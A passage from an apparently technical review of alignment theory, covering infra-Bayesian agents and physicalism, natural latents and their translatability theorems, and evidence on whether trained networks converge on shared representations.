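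The main experiment uses a slot machine with a possible trap. One lever pays 1 on 70% of pulls and the other on 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better lever also has a small chance of a catastrophic −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which lever is better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have priors over both. Some are greedy, meaning they take whichever lever looks better on average. Others use Thompson sampling, meaning they draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior and act as if it were true.

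| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |
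| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped lever. Each such pull adds 9.6 to the regret on average, so the median infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped lever only once. In a safe world, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4, so the largest possible regret over 100 pulls is 40. A median of 39.6 therefore means the agent chose the worse lever 99 times out of 100.

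These figures also show how much the results depend on the Bayesian agent's prior. Once a greedy agent knows which lever gives a reward more often, avoiding that lever is worthwhile if the chance of a risky world is above 4%, the break-even point (0.04 × 9.6 = 0.96 × 0.4). Almost any prior that gave the trap more than a negligible probability would have produced the cautious behaviour. The agent that did badly started with a 1% probability of a risky world when the true probability was 99%.

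The trap bandit doesn't test the problem infra-Bayesianism was built for, in which the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses. The Bayesian agent had a bad prior, but its hypotheses included both the safe and the risky world. A more informative experiment would test the harder case in Kosoy's argument against averaging over a credal set, where a Bayesian's false assumptions about the unpredictable odd bits of a sequence stop it from learning the regular even bits.

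Another test does involve uncertainty that no amount of data removes. The payout probabilities change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which pays with probability at least 0.4, and would keep pulling it however often the first did better. Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one combination in which each lever's probability is at one end of its range. Only one of the four such combinations favours the first lever, with probabilities of 0.7 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second lever.

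In the version of Newcomb's problem tested, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor has accuracy α, one-boxing pays 10α dollars on average and two-boxing pays 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent made the best choice at every accuracy tested. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An evidential agent would one-box too. The result is stronger evidence for choosing among whole policies than for using credal sets.

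All these problems are stateless, meaning that the agent's choice doesn't change the situation it faces next. The hypothesis sets are tiny, and nothing in the program resembles a neural network. Aryal and colleagues add that their agents' regret still grows in proportion to time. Work on problems with several steps has begun.

### Whether worst-case choice is too timid

A common complaint about infra-Bayesianism is that sensible people don't plan for the worst case. In the worst case, a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, and planning for that doesn't help them decide what to do this afternoon. Defenders answer that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't find out. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis, but it has a prior over many hypotheses, and one of them can put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke. An agent that learns this hypothesis will plan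 accordingly.

The answer works if the designer treats the right uncertainties as Knightian, but the theorems don't determine which those are. The trap bandit's designers put "safe" and "risky" into one credal set, so the agent kept assuming the trap was there. Had they made these two separate hypotheses with prior weights, the agent would have behaved much like a Bayesian. By the theory's own standard, the cautious agent in the safe world did nothing wrong, because its hypothesis guaranteed 0.3 a pull and it earned about that. An agent can therefore have low regret by this standard and still lose a lot in the ordinary sense.

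Critics also point out, correctly, that an agent that can't list every possibility can't find the true worst case. But the regret bounds require only one hypothesis that is true, even if incomplete, and specific enough to guarantee something useful. If each hypothesis is either false or too vague, the agent has no useful guarantee.

### Physicalism: which programs the world runs

The agents above still have a clean boundary, with actions going out and observations coming in. Kosoy and Appel tried to remove it in 2021 with infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy explained why in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The laws of physics describe things like quantum fields, but an agent such as AIXI has to predict the pixels of its camera. Its hypotheses therefore need "bridge rules" to translate the physics into pixels, and these rules may be far more complicated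 than the physics.

Describing the world in pixels also makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel turns black. The hypothesis "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black" takes only a few more bits to write than "the laws of physics stay the same", so the agent has to take it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it because nothing in physics singles out that camera.

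A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical universe and the output of every program. The two are linked because, for example, the number on a computer's screen is the output of the program it ran. To judge whether the universe runs a given program, the agent compares how the universe would look if the program output 0 with how it would look if the program output 1. The agent concludes that the universe runs the program if the two cases look completely different, has no reason to think so if they look the same, and assigns a probability in between if they partly overlap. Kosoy and Appel call this calculation the *bridge transform*. It needs Knightian uncertainty about the output, because an agent already certain of the output has nothing to compare.

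The agent then looks for its own source code. Suppose a hypothesis implies that the universe would look different depending on whether the agent's code responds to the sight of a red room by raising the agent's left hand or its right. That hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, and the agent can work this out without a bridge rule.

Physicalist agents can care only about which programs run and what they output. They value a simulated happy person as much as any other happy person, and the number of copies makes no difference to them. Kosoy doubts that this number is well defined, because it is unclear whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors is running one copy of a program or two.

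The theory has an awkward consequence called the *monotonicity principle*, which says that the agent's preferences must never count an extra running program as a loss. Any description of the universe might leave out finer detail in which more programs are running, so the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. The agent judges its options by the worst case, in which the program runs whatever the agent does, so wanting it not to run is pointless. As a result, the agent can't want to prevent a life of suffering, and the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome.

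People do have such wishes, and Kosoy has called this the strongest objection to the formalism. David Matolcsi published "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism" in February 2023. That April, he argued in a second essay that infra-Bayesianism itself leads naturally to the principle and that this is a problem. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists both essays. If Matolcsi is right, giving up physicalism would not be enough to avoid the principle. Kosoy has responded to the general objection by keeping the framework as the best available guess, while granting that every known way to avoid the problem requires accepting something philosophically strange.

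*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) proposes another solution, with new definitions that remove the requirement. An agent that can never rule out that a program is running, and always assumes the worst, can't act on a wish to prevent it from running, so any solution has to reject at least one step of this argument.

Physicalism also has less mathematical support than the rest of the theory. Kosoy told Filan that the original article proves no bounds on an agent's losses, though its ideas should yield simple ones. For example, if an agent can learn which universe it is in from an experiment that adds nothing to its losses, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. Even this requires care, because an agent that might be a simulation with false memories can't learn from what it remembers. Kosoy and Appel solve this by having the agent treat an action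 as its own choice only if the universe has also run the agent through every earlier step of the history it remembers.

### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy hopes to use physicalism to align an AI with its users. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal by Kosoy, names Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate protocol. It grew out of Kosoy's earlier proposal, PreDCA. Roughly, the AI would use the bridge transform to find which programs the universe runs, and pick out those that behave like agents, meaning they pursue some fairly simple goal unusually well. Among these it would look for its precursors, the agents whose choices determined whether the AI would exist. It would then identify its users among the precursors, infer from their behaviour what they want, and pursue that.

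The AI would thus pursue its users' goals more skilfully than they do, whereas an ordinary imitator would also copy their mistakes. But each step needs a robust definition, and Kosoy's main worry about PreDCA was that its definition of a precursor might be seriously flawed. The monotonicity principle also does more damage here than elsewhere. If the AI can represent only goals in which running a program is never bad, it will misinterpret any user who wants to prevent suffering.

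Critics doubt that real AI systems will resemble the theory closely enough for it to apply. One thinks the first dangerous AIs may well not be very coherent, and notes that they would at best approximate an infra-Bayesian ideal. Kosoy guesses that understanding the ideal will still give useful insight into the approximations. Another researcher expects that any version able to compete with today's language models would amount to training them to generalise more cautiously, and that few of the theorems would carry over. Kosoy doesn't think building a safer language-model agent is a workable route to alignment, and wants the theory of agents in place before judging which approaches are promising.

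Working in that order takes time. Kosoy lists unfinished work on agents that reason about their own thinking, which might explain how to handle traps, and on learning from how real-world patterns combine, which might make the algorithms fast enough to use. ALTER, an Israeli non-profit that employs Kosoy, reported in 2026 that the research group had funding until about the end of 2027. In 2025 Kosoy thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained before the theory would be needed.

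## Natural latents: when two minds must share a concept

Soares and Fallenstein's diamond-making machine can't pursue its goal until something locates the carbon atoms in its model of the world. Anyone who gives an AI a goal faces the same difficulty, because the AI may divide the world into different variables from the ones people use. Accurate predictions don't show which variables it uses. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can agree about everything anyone could observe and still differ about what lies behind the observations.

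In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two such models must still translate. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations, but each explains them with its own latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out hers. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so the guarantee must cover every latent he might use.

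### Independence, Bayes nets and bits

Two quantities are *independent* if learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. They are *conditionally independent* given a third quantity if the same is true for someone who already knows the third. If a coin's bias is unknown, ten heads in a row make another head more likely, so the flips are not independent. But they are conditionally independent given the bias, because someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about the next flip from the last ten.

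A *Bayes net* expresses such facts as a graph, in which each variable depends directly only on the variables with arrows into it. For two batches of flips, X₁ and X₂, and a bias Λ, the graph has one arrow from Λ to each batch. It stands for this factorisation:

$$P[\Lambda, X_1, X_2] = P[\Lambda]\,P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

An arrow permits a dependence without requiring one, so three completely unrelated variables also satisfy this graph.

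*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone learns X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P:

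$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the data come from P, this is the average evidence, in bits, that one observation provides against Q. Wentworth and Lorell use it to measure how badly a distribution fits a graph, by comparing the true distribution with the product of factors the graph represents. For the graph above, this is how many bits of information one batch still provides about the other once Λ is known.

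### Mediation and redundancy

A latent *mediates* between two observables X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given the latent. It is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it, so that the latent always equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Let the observables be the exact states of two small, well-separated regions of the gas. Measuring either region gives almost the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in the other, so temperature also mediates.

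An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, describes variables that satisfy only one of the conditions. A redundant variable may contain too little information to mediate. "Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C", for example, leaves out most of what the two regions share. A mediator may also contain too much information to be redundant, as when the temperature and pressure are combined with the result of an unrelated die roll, which can't be determined from either region.

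Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

To prove it, we fix any value of Λ. The observables are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both also equal Λ′. If Λ′ takes some value with probability p, the chance that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both take that value is p × p, because they are independent, and also p, because they are always equal. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

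A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. If two latents are natural over the same observables, each determines the other, so they are the same concept.

### The translatability theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same joint distribution to X₁ and X₂, and each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Mediation is a reasonable requirement, because a latent that doesn't mediate leaves part of the connection between the observables unexplained. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

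One direction follows at once from the first theorem. Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, so Bob's determines hers.

For the other direction, suppose Alice has her guarantee. It must hold for any mediator Bob might choose, including X₁ itself. X₁ mediates trivially, because once X₁ is known, X₂ can't reveal anything more about it. So Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. That makes it redundant, and it mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

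The assumption that Alice's own latent mediates is needed here. Without it, she could use a constant, which is trivially a function of any variable but explains none of the dependence between the observed variables.

The translation works in only one direction, since Bob's latent may contain a good deal that Alice's doesn't. If Alice's latent isn't natural, the theorem doesn't rule out Bob using the same one by chance, but she can't count on it.

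### What approximation adds

No two regions of a gas give exactly the same temperature, so a theorem about exact latents would rarely apply. Wentworth and Lorell prove that small failures of the conditions cause only small failures of the conclusion. If Λ mediates to within ε_med bits, and each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\,\epsilon_{red}$$

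The proof starts with a graph that has arrows from Λ to X₁ and X₂ and fits the true distribution to within ε_med. Each observable nearly determines Λ′, so we can add an arrow from each one to its own copy of Λ′, raising the error by at most ε_red each time. The only path between the two copies runs through Λ, so they are nearly independent given Λ. Since both are copies of the same variable, this is possible only if hardly any uncertainty about Λ′ remains once Λ is known.

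Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's to within the mediation error of his latent plus twice the redundancy error of hers. Conversely, if every mediator Bob could use determines Alice's latent to within ε bits, then X₁ and X₂ each do too, so her latent is redundant to within ε.

### Two cases with a few bits

Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, and let the observables be the pairs (A, B) and (A, C). A is a natural latent because either pair determines it and, once it is known, only the independent bits B and C remain uncertain. Bob might use a different latent, such as A together with his own coin flip, or the whole second pair. Any latent he uses determines A if it mediates between the observables.

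Alice would lose her guarantee if she used the pair (A, B) as her latent. The pair mediates, but Bob might use A alone, which doesn't determine B. A constant would also fail, because it leaves one bit of shared information unexplained.

If the observables X₁ and X₂ are two fair bits that agree 90% of the time, no exact natural latent exists. A redundant variable would need f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) in every case that can occur. All four combinations of bits can occur, so f₁(0), f₁(1), f₂(0) and f₂(1) must all be equal, which makes the variable a constant. A constant mediates only if the bits are independent, and these bits aren't.

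The table gives the errors, in bits, of three approximate latents. The third is a hidden fair bit, and each observable is a copy of it with a 5.3% chance of error. Two such copies agree 90% of the time, as required.

| Latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty left by the first bit | Uncertainty left by the second bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| The first bit | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
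| A hidden bit with imperfect copies | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The 0.47 is the entropy of whether the second bit matches the first, which it does 90% of the time. The 0.53 is the one bit that the observables would share if they always agreed, minus that 0.47. If Alice uses the first bit and Bob uses the second, both latents mediate perfectly and the agents make identical predictions, but someone who translates Bob's latent into Alice's will be wrong one time in ten.

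### A thousand flips and a median

Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example has many more observations. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second usually gives the same answer. Summing over all possible pairs of counts, Wentworth and Lorell find that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a prior probability of about 0.06, and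 her uncertainty is then roughly one bit.

By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch leaves no uncertainty.

The median isn't a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate. If Carol knows only that heads were in the majority, seeing 900 heads in the first batch still gives her reason to expect about 900 in the second. A natural latent for the two batches has to be closer to the bias itself, but neither batch is enough to work out the bias to a hundred decimal places. The exact number of heads in all 2,000 flips is worse. Neither batch reveals that total alone, and given the total, the count in one batch fixes the count in the other, so the batches are far from independent. The earlier *Natural Latents* makes the same point about the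 average results of many die rolls, and warns that the subtlest mistakes with natural latents tend to involve such excess precision. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover, but leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained.

Each batch must also contain enough data. If each batch were a single flip, the bias would still mediate, but one flip gives very little information about it, so no good natural latent would exist. For the same reason, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into two large ones. Their error bounds get worse as the number of separate observables grows.

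### Agents that predict slightly different things

The translatability theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the two observables, though they may disagree about everything else. A person and a more capable AI would rarely agree exactly even about these, so we would like a version in which similar predictions lead to similar latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that the obvious version is false.

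Suppose someone sends a random million-bit message down a channel. Alice is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy of the input. Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is small for a system with two million bits. The message is a natural latent for Alice, and a constant is one for Bob. Both latents have errors of around a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

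Readers of the post doubted that this was a defect. A short, clever experiment can decide between two theories of the brain, and a researcher who reads the result should change concepts. Alice and Bob also hold opposite beliefs about how the channel works, so they aren't similar in any ordinary sense. These doubts are reasonable, but the theorem still lacks a measure of similarity that would let it apply to agents who nearly agree.

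The post offers a partial repair. Each agent constructs its latent by resampling, which means drawing new values for each observable given the others. In the channel example, the two latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of a latent implies about the observables. A similar bound holds in general, although it weakens as the number of observables grows. Another suggestion is to define natural latents by the environment's true distribution, which both agents would then try to approximate.

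### Who decides what the two observables are

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂. In the three-bit case, the observations are four readings: A, B, a second copy of A, and C. Suppose Bob puts both copies of A into one observable and B and C into the other. His two observables are independent, so a constant is a natural latent for him, and he has no reason to use A to explain anything.

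Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind parts of the world separated in space or time, and for a gas almost any such division gives the same temperature. The choice of parts matters more for everyday concepts. You can't tell from a single carbon atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't redundant over atoms. It might be redundant over larger pieces, such as a paw and an ear, but someone has to choose pieces of a suitable size, and the theorem doesn't provide a method for choosing them.

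### Whether a natural latent exists at all

An exact natural latent exists only when the observables obey an exact constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given that shared value. A little noise breaks the constraint. If the second copy of A is wrong 1% of the time, every combination of readings becomes possible, and only constants are exactly redundant. The first copy is still close to a natural latent, because it mediates exactly and the second pair leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it.

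Information theorists have studied the exact version of this problem since the 1970s. Gács and Körner measured the most information that each of two variables determines alone, and Wyner measured the least information that, once known, makes the two independent. An exact natural latent exists when these amounts are equal. For the two bits that agree 90% of the time, the first amount is 0 and the second is about 0.87 bits.

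A constant and a copy of one observable are always available as fallback latents. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), point out that a constant works well when the observables are nearly independent, and a copy works well when they are nearly identical. Neither works as well in between. For two fair bits, the worst case is when they agree about 89% of the time, where each of these latents has an error of half a bit. The fallbacks can also do badly when a perfect latent exists. If the observables are (A, B) and (A, C), a constant and a copy each have an error of one bit, while A has none.

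### Latents that the observations don't pin down

Many useful latents cannot be determined exactly from the observables. The earlier *Natural Latents* allowed for this with a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that, given one observable, the other adds almost no information about the latent. A latent that meets this condition and mediates is a *stochastic* natural latent. The stronger kind, which each observable nearly determines, is a *deterministic* natural latent.

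A reader's example shows how stochastic and deterministic natural latents differ. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs over and a person gets goose pimples at roughly the same temperatures. Given the temperature, the mirror and the skin are nearly independent. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but still doesn't know whether it is 12°C or 14°C. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, while "whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror" is a deterministic one.

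Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but they give a weaker guarantee. Two stochastic latents over the same observables carry nearly the same information about those observables, but each may also contain its own noise, so neither has to be a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a good deterministic one exists too. This is easy to show when the errors are zero, because the possible observations then fall into separate blocks, the observables are independent within each block, and the block's label is the deterministic latent.

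The approximate case was much harder. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025, and that August they published their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through it and found that one step could increase the error without limit. The flaw did not affect the translatability theorem, which concerns only deterministic latents, but it removed the reason for thinking that this theorem covers nearly everything the stochastic theory does.

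Harwood and Gillen then searched for counterexamples to the conjecture by computer. They compared the smallest total errors that deterministic and stochastic latents could achieve. For pairs of binary variables, the deterministic error never exceeded about 1.82 times the stochastic error. For pairs of three-valued variables, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79. They suspected the conjecture was true and guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

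In August 2026, after seven months, Lorell, working with AI models, proved that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic latent. The proof checker Lean verified the proof, and further work with AI models reduced the constant to 96. The best possible constant is at least 1.948, so it could still be close to 2. The difference matters in practice because, to guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of a tenth of a bit, a stochastic latent must have an error of about a thousandth of a bit if the constant is 96, but only a twentieth of a bit if it is 2.

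Wentworth and Lorell offered another $500 for a proof that any two variables have a largest redundant latent, one that contains nearly everything that any other redundant latent contains. They wanted its errors to be at most a small fixed multiple of the error ε allowed in the others. A reader has since posted a counterexample. One observable is a random string of n bits. The other is the same string, except that with probability ε the whole string is erased. Each bit is redundant to within ε, because it is missing from the second observable only with probability ε. But an erasure removes all n bits at once, so when n is large and ε is small, the error of a variable that contains them all exceeds any fixed multiple of ε. A weaker version might still hold, such as one that lets the error grow with the size of the observables.

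## Do different minds converge on the same concepts? Evidence and criticism

The theorems about natural latents establish what two minds must share if a natural latent exists. They leave open how often natural latents exist in the world and whether people and trained networks use them. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is a guess about both. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* states it as the claim that some compact summaries capture the information that matters for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds should converge on them.

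The hypothesis contains three claims, and any of them could be false even if the others are true. *Abstractability* is the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs to know only the gear's angle. *Convergence* is the claim that many kinds of mind find the same summaries. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that ordinary human concepts, such as trees and cars, are among them.

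Each claim, if true, would help alignment. People care about trees and other people rather than arrangements of atoms, and if the world abstracts well, researchers may be able to define such things precisely enough to put them in an AI's goal. If minds converge, what researchers learn about the concepts in one network should carry over to the next, more capable one. If human concepts are among the shared ones, an AI will already have a variable for what its makers mean, which they only have to find. In the most optimistic version, human values are also a shared concept. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that this might give "alignment by default", because a network could find a simple representation of those values without anyone labelling them. Its makers would still have to get it to act on that representation.

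Convergence could hold even if human-compatibility failed. An AI may use concepts that humans lack, just as some ancient cultures had no number zero. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, but the concept of justice may depend on social instincts that humans evolved and an AI has no reason to reproduce. Convergence also requires useful summaries to be distinct from one another. One mind could track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracked the speed squared times the temperature. If all such combinations were equally useful, two minds would rarely choose the same ones.

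### The early theorems

Wentworth's first results concerned information that survives over long distances. In the *telephone theorem*, a message passes along a chain of variables X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, each of which depends only on the one before it. The mutual information I, which is the number of bits one variable reveals about another, can't increase along the chain:

$$I(X_0; X_1) \ge I(X_0; X_2) \ge I(X_0; X_3) \ge \cdots \ge 0$$

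A sequence that never rises and never drops below zero has to level off. Once it has, each link passes on essentially all the information it received about X₀, so any information that survives in the limit travels without error. Suppose each person in a line repeats a yes-or-no message correctly 90% of the time and otherwise reverses it. The tenth repetition is right about 55% of the time, and the fiftieth is practically no better than a coin flip. By contrast, if balls bounce around a box without losing energy, chaos soon destroys any usable record of where they started, but their total energy stays the same.

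The other early result extends the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem from classical statistics. Roughly, the classical theorem is that if a fixed number of summary figures captures everything that a sample of any size reveals about the unknown parameters, the data follow an exponential-family distribution, a mathematically convenient class that includes the normal distribution. Wentworth's version covers systems in which each variable interacts with only a few others. If a summary much smaller than the system captures what the system reveals about the parameters, most of the variables must have this exponential-family form. Wentworth hoped to show that natural abstractions always lead to such distributions, but the proof was wrong, and Wentworth later thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false.

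Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, explains the appeal of this work using the example of a box of gas. Someone with near-perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and enormous computing power could calculate the velocity of particle 57 a long time later. Anyone else, however clever, can do no better than predict it from a standard distribution that depends only on the average energy. A superintelligence would therefore have to use energy, or something equivalent, just as physicists do. Soares shares the hope that concepts such as "tree" and "window" are a little like energy in this way.

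But Soares found that one of the proofs applied only to infinitely many variables, whereas real collections of things, such as windows, are finite. Soares also found a case in which the information shared by infinitely many variables was not the limit of the information shared by larger and larger finite sets, so the theorem couldn't be trusted even as an approximation for large systems. Wentworth has since admitted underestimating how hard the finite case would be.

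The theorems about natural latents largely answer this complaint, because they apply to finite systems and come with error bounds. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* also asks whether agents who make the same predictions use concepts that can be translated into one another, rather than what information survives over long distances.

### What the theory leaves out

Soares considers a critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner more thorough than the review. Critics have pointed to several gaps that natural latents don't close.

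The most serious criticism for alignment is that the theorems don't account for computational difficulty. A one-way permutation scrambles numbers so that each output comes from exactly one input, but recovering the input would take an infeasible amount of computation. The scrambled number still determines the original, so the two are equivalent in information theory. If an AI's variables were related to ours like this, a translation would exist but nobody could carry it out. Wentworth accepted this criticism and made the encoding of abstractions a main focus of research.

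Critics also argue that redundancy depends on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles on a line are either both to the left of its midpoint or both to the right. One can then tell from either particle's position which side the other is on. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Knowing one of these numbers may not help to predict the other, in which case the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replies that physics strongly favours variables that each describe one small region of space. The critics object that physicists use centres of mass all the time. Wentworth's reply also does little to explain more abstract concepts. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three objects, but nobody could discover the number three by examining any one of them.

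Another complaint is that the hypothesis is hard to refute. Because it only requires *most* minds to converge, a defender can dismiss any mind that doesn't as an exception. Soares makes the more definite prediction that once the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be a great many natural abstractions, and which ones a mind uses will depend on its architecture, training and objectives. Researchers can investigate this by comparing networks that differ in those respects.

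### Do trained networks agree?

Most of the evidence comes from machine learning research that does not use Wentworth's theory. A network turns each input into a list of numbers called a *representation*, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

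Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. The models that performed well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones differed more from each other. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images paired with their captions. For each pair, they listed the pairs with the most similar images according to the vision model and those with the most similar captions according to the language model. The score is the fraction of listed pairs that appear on both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores when compared with vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

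The agreement was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same 1,024 image–caption pairs. With lists of ten neighbours, a typical vision model and language model scored 0.135, meaning that they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance.

On some measures, part of the upward trend was also an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Longer lists of numbers produce more chance similarity, and networks with more layers have more pairs of layers to compare, from which the best match is reported. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions, measured how high the scores went by chance, and counted only the excess. Across 204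 pairs of models, the correlation between language ability and agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

Others doubt that the convergence is only local. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend in overall geometry, so it treats the question as open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relationships between items converge across the whole dataset, but less strongly when the test requires closer agreement on distances.

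Koepke and colleagues found a more basic limit, which is that two models choosing from only 1,024 items may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. When the collection grew to 15 million items, the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest match might now be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, fell much less. When the lists of neighbours grew with the collection, so that they always held the nearest 1% of items, agreement between vision and language models stayed steady. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but differ on the details.

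Longer captions did not remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labelled photographs. Language models agreed almost perfectly with one another on which photographs within a category were similar, so their fine distinctions weren't noise. But on the ordering of all the photographs, language models agreed with vision models only 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with one another. Lengthening the captions beyond 100 to 250 words brought little improvement.

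They also tested 55 language models and found that recent models no longer followed the upward trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this departure to poor captions. Among 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful descriptions that people wrote for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after another model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. On these better captions the agreement score passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But each test again used 1,024 pairs, so the results restore the trend only for broad categories.

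These results weaken Huh and colleagues' claim more than they weaken the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two minds can share the concept of a car but disagree about which cars are most alike. A natural latent only has to be recoverable from each model, however the model arranges its other information. High scores are likewise weak support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because they don't identify any particular shared variable.

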